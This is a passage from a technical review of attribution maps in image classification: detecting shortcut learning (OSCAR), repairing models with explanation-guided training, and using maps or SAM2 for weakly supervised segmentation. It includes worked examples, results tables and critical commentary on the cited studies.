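Some shortcuts are invisible even to experts. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, and clinicians generally can't. If a diagnostic model uses such a cue, looking at its maps is unlikely to help. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, present a method for this situation, OSCAR, which never asks a person to recognise anything. It compares the maps of three models:

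- the audited model, which predicts the diagnosis and may use the patient's sex to do so;
- an attribute model, trained to predict sex from the same kind of image;
- a reference model, trained to predict the diagnosis from data in which sex and diagnosis are roughly unrelated.

OSCAR divides every image into the same regions and ranks them by their average score in the map, with 1 as the most important. Each region's median rank over all test images then gives one overall ranking per model. If the audited model uses sex, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute model. But all three models process the same images, so their rankings might agree for other reasons. To correct for this, OSCAR fits a straight line that predicts the audited model's ranks from the reference model's ranks, and keeps the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. It does the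 same for the attribute model. The correlation between the two sets of residuals, known as a partial correlation, is the measure of shortcut use.

Here is an invented example with four regions of a face, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the suspected shortcut is gender:

| Region | Reference rank | Attribute rank | Audited rank | Attribute residual | Audited residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
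| Hair | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Eyes | 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.7 | 0.7 | −0.49 |
| Mouth | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1.3 | −1.7 | 2.21 |
| Background | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The audited ranking has a correlation of only 0.40 with the attribute ranking. The products add up to 2.80, and dividing by 4.20, the sum of the squared residuals (the same for both models here), gives a partial correlation of 0.67. Most of it comes from the mouth, which both models rank as more important than the reference model would predict. OSCAR displays such products as a map of where the shortcut lies, but a region can also have a large product because both models rank it as less important than expected, which does not make it a shortcut. The background makes the second largest contribution here for that reason.

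Achara and colleagues tried OSCAR on photographs of faces (hair colour and gender), chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs and sex) and brain scans (Alzheimer's disease and sex). In the face photographs used to train the audited model, nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men. The partial correlations, computed from Grad-CAM maps, were between 0.76 and 0.97 on the three datasets. To test whether the measure would also fall when there was no shortcut, they raised the share of training images that broke the pattern from 0.5% to 40% for the faces and the X-rays. The partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. The plain correlation between the two models hardly changed for the X-rays, as one would expect if much of it comes from the images rather than the shortcut.

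This comparison between models partly solves the problem with the watermarks. If all three models' maps highlight a bright area equally, subtracting the reference model's share removes it. The comparison also distinguishes using an attribute from merely encoding it. A simple classifier could read the patient's sex from the internal features of the audited X-ray model with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, but it did almost as well with the balanced model, at 0.91.

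To test whether the regions matter, Achara and colleagues turned down the model's features in the regions that OSCAR linked to gender and turned up those in the regions it linked to hair colour. For one network, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender rose from 21% to 75%. When they moved the same weights to other places, it stayed at 21% on average. For the X-rays, the gains were small or absent, perhaps because fluid around the lungs doesn't always appear in the same place.

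OSCAR also gives a p-value, which it computes by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and counting how often chance produces as strong a correlation. Shuffling treats the regions as independent, but neighbouring regions of a coarse Grad-CAM map have similar scores, so the p-values are probably too small. The correlation also fell as the data became more balanced, which is better evidence that the measure works.

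The images must also be roughly aligned, so that a given region shows the same part of the body in each. The larger restriction is that someone must already suspect the attribute and have labels for it. OSCAR can find an unsuspected cue to the patient's sex, but it cannot discover that sex is the attribute causing the problem.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

Because OSCAR produces one map for a whole dataset, it can miss a cue that only some of the images contain. In a 2026 paper, Achara and colleagues instead make two maps for each image, one of the regions where the audited model agrees with the attribute model and one of the regions where it agrees with the reference model. A program then looks for patterns that recur across images, usually by describing each pair of maps as a mixture of eight typical patterns, which the researchers call shortcut groups.

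They tested this on faces, chest X-rays, birds on land or water backgrounds, tissue samples from different hospitals, and skin lesions from two collections. For example, an auditor looking at the ten face images that best fitted one group would see that nine showed men, eight showed blond people, and the model got nine wrong. Blond men were one of the two rare combinations in the training data.

Achara and colleagues measured how useful the groups are by computing each group's error rate on half of the test images and using it to rank the other half by risk. They then counted the errors in the riskiest fifth of that second half. A random fifth would contain about 20% of the half's errors.

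| Dataset | Errors found, vision transformer | Errors found, ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 57.1% | 40.2% |
| Birds | 48.1% | 73.8% |
| Tissue samples | 43.4% | 46.2% |
| Skin lesions | 40.2% | 31.5% |

This would save an auditor a lot of time, but it is weaker evidence that the groups locate the shortcuts. The researchers repeated the ranking using the regions where the audited model and the comparison models disagree, which should not mark a shortcut. Ranking by these regions found more errors than ranking by the original ones in seven of the ten cases. The maps evidently contain information about which images the model will get wrong, but that information isn't confined to the regions the method identifies as shortcuts. The images selected also varied between training runs, overlapping by 26% to 53%.

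Results from masking are similarly mixed. When Achara and colleagues masked the eighth of each image most strongly linked to the task, accuracy usually fell sharply, by 18.5 points for the transformer on birds. Masking the eighth most strongly linked to the shortcut had much less effect, and often none. If those regions held the shortcut, masking them should have narrowed the gap between the groups of images the model handles best and worst. The gap narrowed in most of the tests on chest X-rays but widened for faces, birds and tissue samples. A shortcut such as a water background may cover too much of the image for masking an eighth of it to make a difference.

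The method still needs labels for one suspected attribute at a time. Achara and colleagues suggest finding candidate attributes with slice discovery methods, which search for subsets of the data where a model makes unusually many errors. The suspicion would then come from the model's errors, and the maps would show where in the image the suspected cue might be.

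## Can maps be used to repair a model?

Once an auditor has confirmed that a model relies on a shortcut, the simplest remedy is to retrain the model on data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label, but such data may not exist, especially in medicine. Researchers have therefore tried using attribution maps to repair the model. Some train the model so that its maps don't highlight regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. Others use the maps to group the training images by whether they contain the shortcut, then use this grouping in a method that corrects the model.

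### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put a gradient map into the quantity that training minimises. For each training example n, someone supplies a mask with an entry Aₙᵢ for each part i of the input. The entry is 1 if that part should not matter and 0 otherwise. The loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

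The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which rewards correct answers. Here yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class k, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class. The second term penalizes the model for relying on irrelevant parts of the input. It takes the gradient of the summed log probabilities, keeps only the parts that the mask marks as irrelevant, and squares them. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights θⱼ. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

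Suppose a two-class model's raw score is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the mask marks one input, a hospital tag with weight w, as irrelevant. If the model gives the correct class a probability of p, the squared gradient is w²(1 − 2p)². With w = 2 and p = 0.9, that is 2.56, while the cross-entropy is only 0.11. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering w, which is the intended repair. But it can also move p towards 0.5, which makes the model less confident without making it ignore the tag.

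Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant regions rather than enlarge them in relevant ones. An important feature can rightly have a small gradient when the example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also chose to penalize gradients in the regions marked irrelevant rather than delete those regions, because human annotations may be imprecise.

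The usual method of choosing λ₁ by validation accuracy fails here because the validation data normally contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal (roughly 0.04 in the example above). Being wrong by a factor of ten did little harm, but with a much larger λ₁ their model did no better than guessing.

Their clearest test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test images. When training penalized the network for relying on the squares, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as when it was trained on ordinary digits.

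The penalty's effect depended on which regions were marked as irrelevant. On tiny artificial images that a network could classify either by the corners or by three pixels in the top row, networks trained without a penalty always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made them learn the top-row rule, but with small training sets it gave lower accuracy than no penalty. Marking everything except the corners as irrelevant let a network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty.

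When nobody can supply masks, Ross and colleagues train one model, mark the places where its gradients are largest, and train a second model with a penalty on those places. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the maps stop changing, and an expert then chooses among the models. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but in the last repetition the network began using the squares again in some cases.

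The person who draws the masks has to know which inputs a good model can do without. This is harder than knowing which inputs are informative. In the worked example with two electrodes, a neuroscientist could reasonably mark the second electrode as irrelevant because it picks up only the heartbeat. The penalty would then push that electrode's weight to zero, and accuracy would fall from 100% to about 75%.

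A small gradient in the marked region is also weak evidence that the repair worked. Because of saturation, a model can depend on a feature and still have a gradient near zero at every training example. The digit classifier's accuracy on squares with random shades, rather than the look of its new maps, shows that it improved.

### Guiding a model with boxes

Drawing an exact mask for every image is expensive. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, asked how far rough boxes around the objects would do instead. They fine-tuned image classifiers on two standard collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, with a loss of the form

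L = L_class + λ × L_loc

where L_loc depends on how well the map for a class fits the box around the object. They compared four versions of L_loc:

- L1 measures the difference between the map and the box, so it is lowest when the map fills the box evenly and is blank outside it.
- PPCE, a per-pixel cross-entropy, rewards high scores inside the box but ignores everything outside.
- RRR* generalises the penalty by Ross and colleagues to other kinds of map. It penalises scores outside the box and ignores the inside.
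- Energy maximises the share of the map's positive scores that falls inside the box.

The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between accuracy and the share of the map inside the box, as expected, since it maximises that share directly. L1 gave the best overlap between map and box for the same reason. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, results with L1 got markedly worse, while those with Energy hardly changed, because Energy leaves the model free to use any part of the box. Boxes on only 25 images, 1% of the PASCAL VOC training set, were enough to raise the share inside the box by up to 23 percentage points with little drop in accuracy.

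On these ordinary photographs, moving the map onto the object usually lowered accuracy somewhat, although a few of the guided models improved in both accuracy and map placement. The test photographs have the same typical backgrounds as the training photographs, so a model that ignores the background loses useful evidence.

To test whether guidance can remove a shortcut, they used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite pictures. In the training images, every waterbird has a water background and every landbird has a land background. In the test images, the background is independent of the bird. They supplied boxes for 1% of the training images and averaged the results over four runs. They also reversed the task: the model had to name the background, and the guidance favoured the area outside the box.

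| Guidance | Naming the bird: waterbirds on land | Naming the bird: all images | Naming the background: waterbirds on land | Naming the background: all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| Energy | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |
| L1 | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |

The reversed task is a good control because birds and backgrounds always go together in training, so both tasks have the same training images and labels, and only the guidance differs. This is also why the two unguided results for waterbirds on land add up to 100%. An unguided model puts 43.4% of the pictures of waterbirds on land in the "water" class. Guiding it towards the bird with the Energy loss raises this to 56.1%, and guiding it towards the background lowers it to 37.2%. Guidance that only made the model more cautious in general would be unlikely to shift this percentage in opposite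 directions.

The repair is far from complete, though. Even the best guided model recognises waterbirds on land only slightly more often than chance.

### The experiment with random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) showed in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* that an improvement can be general and have nothing to do with the marked regions. They studied models that answer questions about pictures, often without using the picture. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a model can do well by always answering "tennis" to such questions. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this problem because the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets.

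Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised test accuracy on this dataset 8 to 10 points by training a model to respond to the relevant parts of the picture. HINT penalises a model when its gradients rank the regions of the picture differently from human attention maps. SCR uses people's written explanations to divide the regions into influential and non-influential ones. It penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to a non-influential region than to an influential one. It also penalises the model if a wrong answer is more sensitive to the most influential region than the correct answer is.

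Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they inverted the human scores, so the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant. In another they gave each region a random score, and in a third they drew new random scores in every pass through the data. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. VQAv2 is a related dataset in which the common answers are the same in training and testing.

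| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CPv2 test | SCR, VQA-CPv2 test | HINT, VQA-CPv2 training | SCR, VQA-CPv2 training | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

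The model without either method scored 40.1% on the VQA-CPv2 test, 84.0% in training and 64.4% on VQAv2. So irrelevant and random regions produced the whole improvement. The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant. The version with human regions and each of the other versions were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

They attribute this to regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The extra training term conflicts with the task, whichever image regions it uses, and accuracy on the training set drops by 8 to 14 points. The model partly loses its bias towards answers that were common in training. That helps on VQA-CPv2, where those answers are misleading, and hurts on VQAv2, where they are useful.

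If this is right, any mild interference with training should work. Shrestha and colleagues tried one that makes no use of the picture's regions. They kept the usual loss and, on a fixed 1% of the training data, added a second one that treats every answer as wrong, including the correct one. For the correct answer with probability p, the two losses add up to −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so training keeps the model from giving any answer a probability near 1 on those examples. The model scored 48.9% on the test, between HINT and SCR.

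The human regions had some effect on the maps. The most influential region was among the three most relevant for 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, which were higher shares than with irrelevant or random regions. The human regions had no such advantage in accuracy, so a method can make maps more plausible and raise accuracy without the better maps causing the gain.

The finding covers two methods and one base model, on a dataset where forgetting is unusually helpful. It doesn't overturn the results on digits or Waterbirds-100, where changing the marked region changed what the model learned. But since 2020, a rise in accuracy alone has not been good evidence that training on maps works as intended. Repeating the training with wrong regions takes little more work than the original experiment, and would usually show whether the gain depends on marking the right ones.

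### Two later methods

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, apply the idea to models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about a picture. Their map estimates how much each patch of the picture contributes directly, through the attention layers, to the words the model produces. To trace the influence that passes through the written reasoning, they multiply the attention weights from picture to reasoning by those from reasoning to answer. Each of the 8,080 training questions has a box around the part of the picture needed to answer it, and the map's score is

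alignment = total score inside the box / total score in the whole picture

This is the same quantity as in the Energy loss, but here it serves as a reward. The model writes eight responses to each question. Each response earns up to one point for its alignment, one point if the answer is correct and one if the format is right. Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

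Before this stage, Gong and colleagues trained the model on about 273,000 worked examples of reasoning. The table gives the results for the larger of their two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over nine of their ten benchmarks (the tenth uses a different scale).

| Training | Average score | Share of the map inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 19.3% |
| Worked examples | 66.0 | 23.7% |
| Worked examples, then rewards for answer and format | 67.1 | 25.3% |
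| Worked examples, then reward for the map only | 68.0 | not reported |
| Worked examples, then all three rewards | 68.6 | 30.1% |

The third row and the last are the fair comparison because they differ only in the map reward. That reward added 1.5 points, more than half of them from a single benchmark in which the model has to find the odd one out among similar objects. The map improved more clearly, from 25.3% to 30.1%, but over half of its total improvement had already happened without the reward.

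The fourth row is the most surprising because a model that was not rewarded for correct answers did better than one that was. Perhaps looking in the right place is most of the task. But the models of Shrestha and colleagues also improved for reasons unrelated to where they looked. A run with random or misplaced boxes would separate these explanations, and Gong and colleagues don't report one.

They do have some evidence that the regions matter. When they replaced their map with one of two simpler versions and kept the same boxes, the average fell to 66.6, slightly below the model with no map reward. So adding a reward based on boxes doesn't automatically help. When they added noise to the pictures inside the boxes, the trained model lost more accuracy than the original, as expected if it had come to rely more on those regions. They also report that the trained model lost less than the original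 when the noise was outside the boxes, but in their figures it loses at least as much accuracy as the original in every case.

Gong and colleagues describe a high alignment score as a sign of faithful reasoning. By the definitions used here, it measures plausibility, since the boxes show where a person would look. They also ran deletion and insertion tests on a model that had not yet been trained to improve the map, and their map did about as well as the best alternatives or better. Once the map is part of the reward, training may raise its score without changing what the answer depends on, so the tests need repeating on the finished model.

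*X-SHIELD* (Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, 2024) describes a training method that needs no annotations. The method hides the features that an attribution map ranks as least important, so the model has to predict without them. The paper reports gains in both accuracy and measures of explanation quality over models trained without the method.

Hiding parts of the input is a well-known way to regularise a model, whichever parts one hides. Comparing models with and without X-SHIELD therefore can't show that using the map to choose the features mattered. The natural control would be to hide the same number of features at random.

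X-SHIELD also differs from the penalty by Ross and colleagues in that it does nothing to discourage shortcuts. Its map ranks features by their importance to the current model. If the model relies on a hospital tag, a faithful map ranks the tag highly, and the method leaves it visible. X-SHIELD may still make a model more robust to missing details.

### Labels from maps

A mask can't describe every shortcut. If the images from one hospital are slightly pinker than those from another, both the shortcut and the evidence are spread across the whole picture. Many correction methods avoid this problem by using group labels, which indicate only whether an example contains the shortcut. Such labels rarely exist, but one might derive them from maps with SpRAy, the clustering procedure that revealed the watermark on the horse pictures.

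Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how well this works. They used five tasks, each with one shortcut:

- judging whether a small square is dark or bright (shortcut: the brightness of the background);
- recognising smiling faces (the opacity of a watermark);
- recognising blond hair (gender);
- finding breast cancer metastases in tissue (the colour cast of the hospital's images);
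- judging whether an ovarian follicle is growing (its size).

The first four came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut appeared in half the images of one class and 2% of the other. That makes nine settings in total. Apart from the follicles, each had only 800 training and 200 validation images, so the rarest combination of class and shortcut had eight training and two validation images.

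In each setting, Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, which learned the shortcut to varying degrees, and then tried to correct it with five methods:

- DFR retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equally many images from each group.
- Group DRO continues to train the whole network, giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it from the features of every image.
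- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction and penalises the gradient of the output along it.
- CFKD adds edited images to the training data and needs no group labels.

RR-ClArC is similar to the penalty by Ross and colleagues, but it penalises a direction in the internal features instead of a region of the picture, so it can handle a colour cast. The direction can be taken from the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect the shortcut, or computed from how each feature varies with the shortcut label. The second option usually worked better in the tests of P-ClArC. It resembles the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues proposed for brain recordings, where classifier weights were misleading for the same reason.

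Delzer and Bender ran the first four methods with the true group labels and again with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy's labels were too poor to use in four of the nine settings: both versions of the hair task, the symmetric tissue task and the asymmetric smiling task. (The paper's text once lists the symmetric smiling task instead, but its tables give SpRAy results for that version and none for the asymmetric one.) The table below gives average-group accuracy, which weights all four combinations of class and shortcut equally, for the other five settings. Each cell gives the result with true labels first, then with SpRAy's.

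| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
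| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

With SpRAy's labels, 19 of the 20 corrections still raised average-group accuracy, though often by less than with true labels. Using SpRAy's labels instead of true ones hurt worst-group accuracy more than average-group accuracy. The next table shows both measures, averaged over settings, with average-group accuracy first.

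| Method | All nine settings, true labels | Five settings, true labels | Five settings, SpRAy's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 64.7 / 22.3 | 63.7 / 22.3 | 63.7 / 22.3 |
| DFR | 68.8 / 35.8 | 69.6 / 44.0 | 65.7 / 38.6 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 / 48.4 | 71.0 / 51.2 | 70.2 / 48.7 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 / 47.9 | 77.6 / 52.0 | 74.3 / 41.1 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 / 60.5 | 79.1 / 57.8 | 75.8 / 48.4 |
| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 84.1 / 63.4 | 85.0 / 64.1 | 85.0 / 64.1 |

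These averages overstate SpRAy's performance because they leave out the settings where it failed. Its labels were nearly perfect for the squares, where the shortcut is simple and fills the background. On the symmetric smiling task, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. On the hair task, the clusters often matched the background colour instead of gender, and on the tissue images they reflected a black bar that happened to occur in only one class. The models may have been using those features too, which would make them real shortcuts that nobody had planned, but SpRAy still missed the one that the experimenters needed to remove.

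The procedure was also far from automatic. Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable labels, probably because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the maps in two dimensions under many settings and drew the clusters by hand, already knowing what the shortcut was. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have found the same clusters. How good the heatmaps looked was also a poor guide to how well they clustered. Clear maps of the face images often gave poor clusters, while rather ugly maps of the squares gave excellent ones. Clustering needs maps that are similar within a group and different between groups, whether or not they are easy to read.

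The weaker results come from having few validation images as well as from poor labels. The smallest groups have only two, so choosing among many trained versions of a model is nearly random. On the symmetric smiling task with SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC produced at least one model about as good as the best one with true labels, but a much worse one scored higher on the validation images. Chance also explains some of the cases where SpRAy's labels appear to beat the true ones.

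P-ClArC improved average-group accuracy everywhere, even with very inaccurate labels, which surprised Delzer and Bender. Given the earlier results with random regions, it would be useful to know how P-ClArC does with random labels, but the study compares SpRAy's labels only with the true ones. It therefore shows how much accuracy is lost by using maps instead of true labels, but not whether maps are better than nothing, or by how much.

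Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally beat the others. Their results support this, but they are hardly evidence for heatmaps, because P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use no attribution map when given true labels. The comparison also puts the two conventional methods, DFR and Group DRO, at a disadvantage. DFR's inventors recommend training the last layer on images the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images (32 in most settings), which the network usually classified perfectly already. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already trained.

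CFKD, the best method overall, doesn't use heatmaps either. A generative model edits each image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has also changed. If a bolder watermark makes the classifier classify an unsmiling face as smiling, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with the label "not smiling". This adds examples to exactly the groups that had almost none.

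The teacher should be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used a second network trained on data without the shortcut. This gave CFKD information about the task that the other methods never received, and anyone who had such data could train on it directly. Both researchers had worked on CFKD before, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful. CFKD failed in one setting, the asymmetric tissue task, where average-group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. They could not tell from the edited images what had gone wrong, because only a pathologist can judge whether such an image is realistic.

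## Can maps stand in for hand-drawn outlines of objects and lesions?

Some of the repair methods used hand-drawn boxes or masks to correct a model's maps. Weakly supervised segmentation instead uses maps in place of hand-drawn outlines. A segmenter, a program that outlines objects, normally learns from thousands of images in which someone has traced every object. Labelling an image "cat" is much quicker, and a map of the classifier's evidence for "cat" suggests where the cat is.

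### From image labels to outlines

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on images labelled only with the classes they contain.
2. Compute a class activation map for each of those classes in each training image.
3. Keep the pixels that score above a threshold. These are the seeds.
4. Expand the seeds to neighbouring pixels that seem to belong to the same object, for example because they have a similar colour and no edge separates them.
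5. Train a segmenter on the expanded seeds as if a person had drawn them.

Researchers score the result by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages this over the classes. The standard benchmark is PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 classes of everyday objects.

The third step is the weak point because training does little to make a classifier respond to the whole object. If a cat's face already gives "cat" a probability p of 0.99, the cross-entropy loss pushes the class score up with a strength of only 1 − p = 0.01, so training hardly rewards the network for also recognising the legs. Legs and fur are also poor evidence for "cat" if another class is "dog". *ModuSeg* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical outcome as maps that cover only scattered fragments of the object.

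To see how this affects the seeds, suppose a photograph is divided into 100 squares and a cat covers 30 of them: 6 for the head, 18 for the body, and 6 for the legs and tail. The cat sits on a cushion that covers another 10. The map gives the head a score of 0.9, the body 0.4, the cushion 0.3, the legs and tail 0.1, and everything else 0. The cushion scores higher than the legs and tail because many of the cats in the training photographs were on cushions.

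| Threshold | What the seed contains | IoU with the cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | head | 6/30 = 0.20 |
| 0.35 | head, body | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| 0.20 | head, body, cushion | 24/40 = 0.60 |
| 0.05 | head, body, cushion, legs and tail | 30/40 = 0.75 |

No threshold selects exactly the cat, because any seed that includes the legs also includes the cushion. Only someone who already has the true outline can tell that 0.35 is the best threshold.

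Choe and colleagues made both points in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), a study of the related task of locating one object per image. They argued that image labels alone don't determine where an object is, since water can be better evidence for "duck" than the duck's feet are. Researchers had got around this problem by tuning thresholds and other settings with location labels that their methods were not supposed to need. Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same small set of images with location labels, separate from the test images. Tuned this way, the five most recent methods were not much better than the original class activation maps from 2016. A simple model trained directly on those labelled images did better than all of these methods.

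### Nine kinds of map against the true outlines

*Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) compared maps from nine attribution methods with hand-drawn outlines, using one ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM that weight the network's grids differently, and KernelSHAP estimates SHAP scores by masking regions. The first three columns of numbers give the IoU on pictures of birds, VOC objects and underwater scenes. The last gives localisation accuracy on VOC, which measures only whether the map points to the object, not how much of it the map covers.

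| Map | Birds | VOC | Underwater | Localisation accuracy, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Score-CAM | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| FasterScore-CAM | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Occlusion | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
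| LIME | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Weighted mixture of maps | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Grad-CAM and LIME also often produced different maps of the same VOC image, with an IoU below 0.4, so a segmenter would learn quite different shapes depending on which method its seeds came from.

Somani and Prasad also report that Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60% of the object on VOC, and that at least 30% of a LIME or SHAP map often fell outside it. The coverage figure is hard to reconcile with Grad-CAM's IoU of 0.70. IoU divides the overlap between the map and the object by their combined area, which is at least as large as the object, so it can't exceed the share of the object that the map covers. With the same outline and threshold, a coverage of 60% would limit the IoU to 0.60. The coverage figure uses outlines from a segmentation model instead of hand-drawn ones, and perhaps a different threshold,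 which may explain the gap. The gap also shows how much such figures depend on the threshold, which has to be chosen separately from the map.

### How much of the credit belongs to SAM2?

The segmentation model was SAM2, the second version of Meta's Segment Anything Model. Given a few points on an object, SAM2 outlines the whole of it without needing a label for it. Somani and Prasad used SAM2 to replace the expansion step. They mixed several maps, giving more weight to maps that agreed with the others and had concentrated scores. The highest-scoring pixels of the mixture became foreground points, the lowest-scoring tenth became background points, and SAM2 drew the outline. The resulting outlines reached an mIoU of 78.4% on VOC, against 79.4% for DeepLabV3+, a 2018 segmenter trained on hand-drawn outlines.

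They attribute this success to SAM2's ability to correct and extend the maps, rather than to the quality of the maps themselves. Grad-CAM's outlines are mediocre, but its maps point to the object 94% of the time. This localisation accuracy may explain why the combination works, since SAM2 needs little more than the object's location to outline it.

Somani and Prasad argue that the maps still deserve some credit, because prompting SAM2 with the mixture scored at least 5 points higher than prompting it with the best single map. The difference shows that the choice of prompt points matters, but it leaves open how much better points taken from the maps are than points chosen without a classifier. A point in the centre of every picture, like the centre control in the video tests, might already do quite well.

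The table also lists an IoU of 0.78 for the mixture on VOC, almost the same as the score of the finished outlines. If 0.78 is the mixture's score before SAM2 processed it, SAM2 added almost nothing, which contradicts the paper's account. It seems more likely that the figure already includes SAM2's corrections.

The comparison with full supervision is also less impressive than it looks, because the original SAM learned from over a billion masks, by Somani and Prasad's count. The pipeline needs no traced outlines of the objects in VOC, but it still depends on a model trained on outlines. They acknowledge this and call the approach "FM-assisted weak supervision" (FM stands for foundation model). Another pipeline in their comparison, which combines image labels with SAM and a larger network, had already reached 81.6%.

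### Pipelines without attribution maps

By 2026, the best pipelines no longer needed attribution maps. In an April 2026 comparison by He and colleagues, their own method, ModuSeg, reached an mIoU of 86.3% on the VOC validation images, while SSR, the strongest method that still started from class activation maps, reached 79.5%. *DiCLIP* (2026), which adds an image generator to CLIP, a model that links pictures to words, reached 78.8% a month later.

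ModuSeg separates finding objects from naming them. A program based on CLIP makes rough masks for the training images, using only classes that appear in each image's labels. ModuSeg trims the uncertain edges of each mask and stores a numerical description of what is left. For a new image, a general-purpose segmenter called EntitySeg cuts the picture into objects without naming them. ModuSeg then gives each object the most common class among the 25 stored descriptions closest to its own. No step uses a classifier's attribution map or needs further training.

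Seed quality explains almost none of ModuSeg's lead over SSR. ModuSeg's rough masks scored 78.8% on the training images and SSR's seeds scored 78.7%, yet the final results differ by 6.8 points. He and colleagues also replaced parts of ModuSeg with hand-drawn outlines. On VOC, using these outlines for the stored descriptions raised the result only from 86.3% to 86.7%, while using them in place of EntitySeg's outlines raised it to 95.7%. On COCO, a larger and harder collection, using them for the stored descriptions helped more, raising the result from 56.7% to 62.5%.

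The figures from He and colleagues suggest that a segmenter can score higher than its seeds, which Somani and Prasad had described as a ceiling on what it can learn. WeakCLIP, for instance, started from seeds that scored 61.7% on the training images and ended with 74.0% on the validation images.

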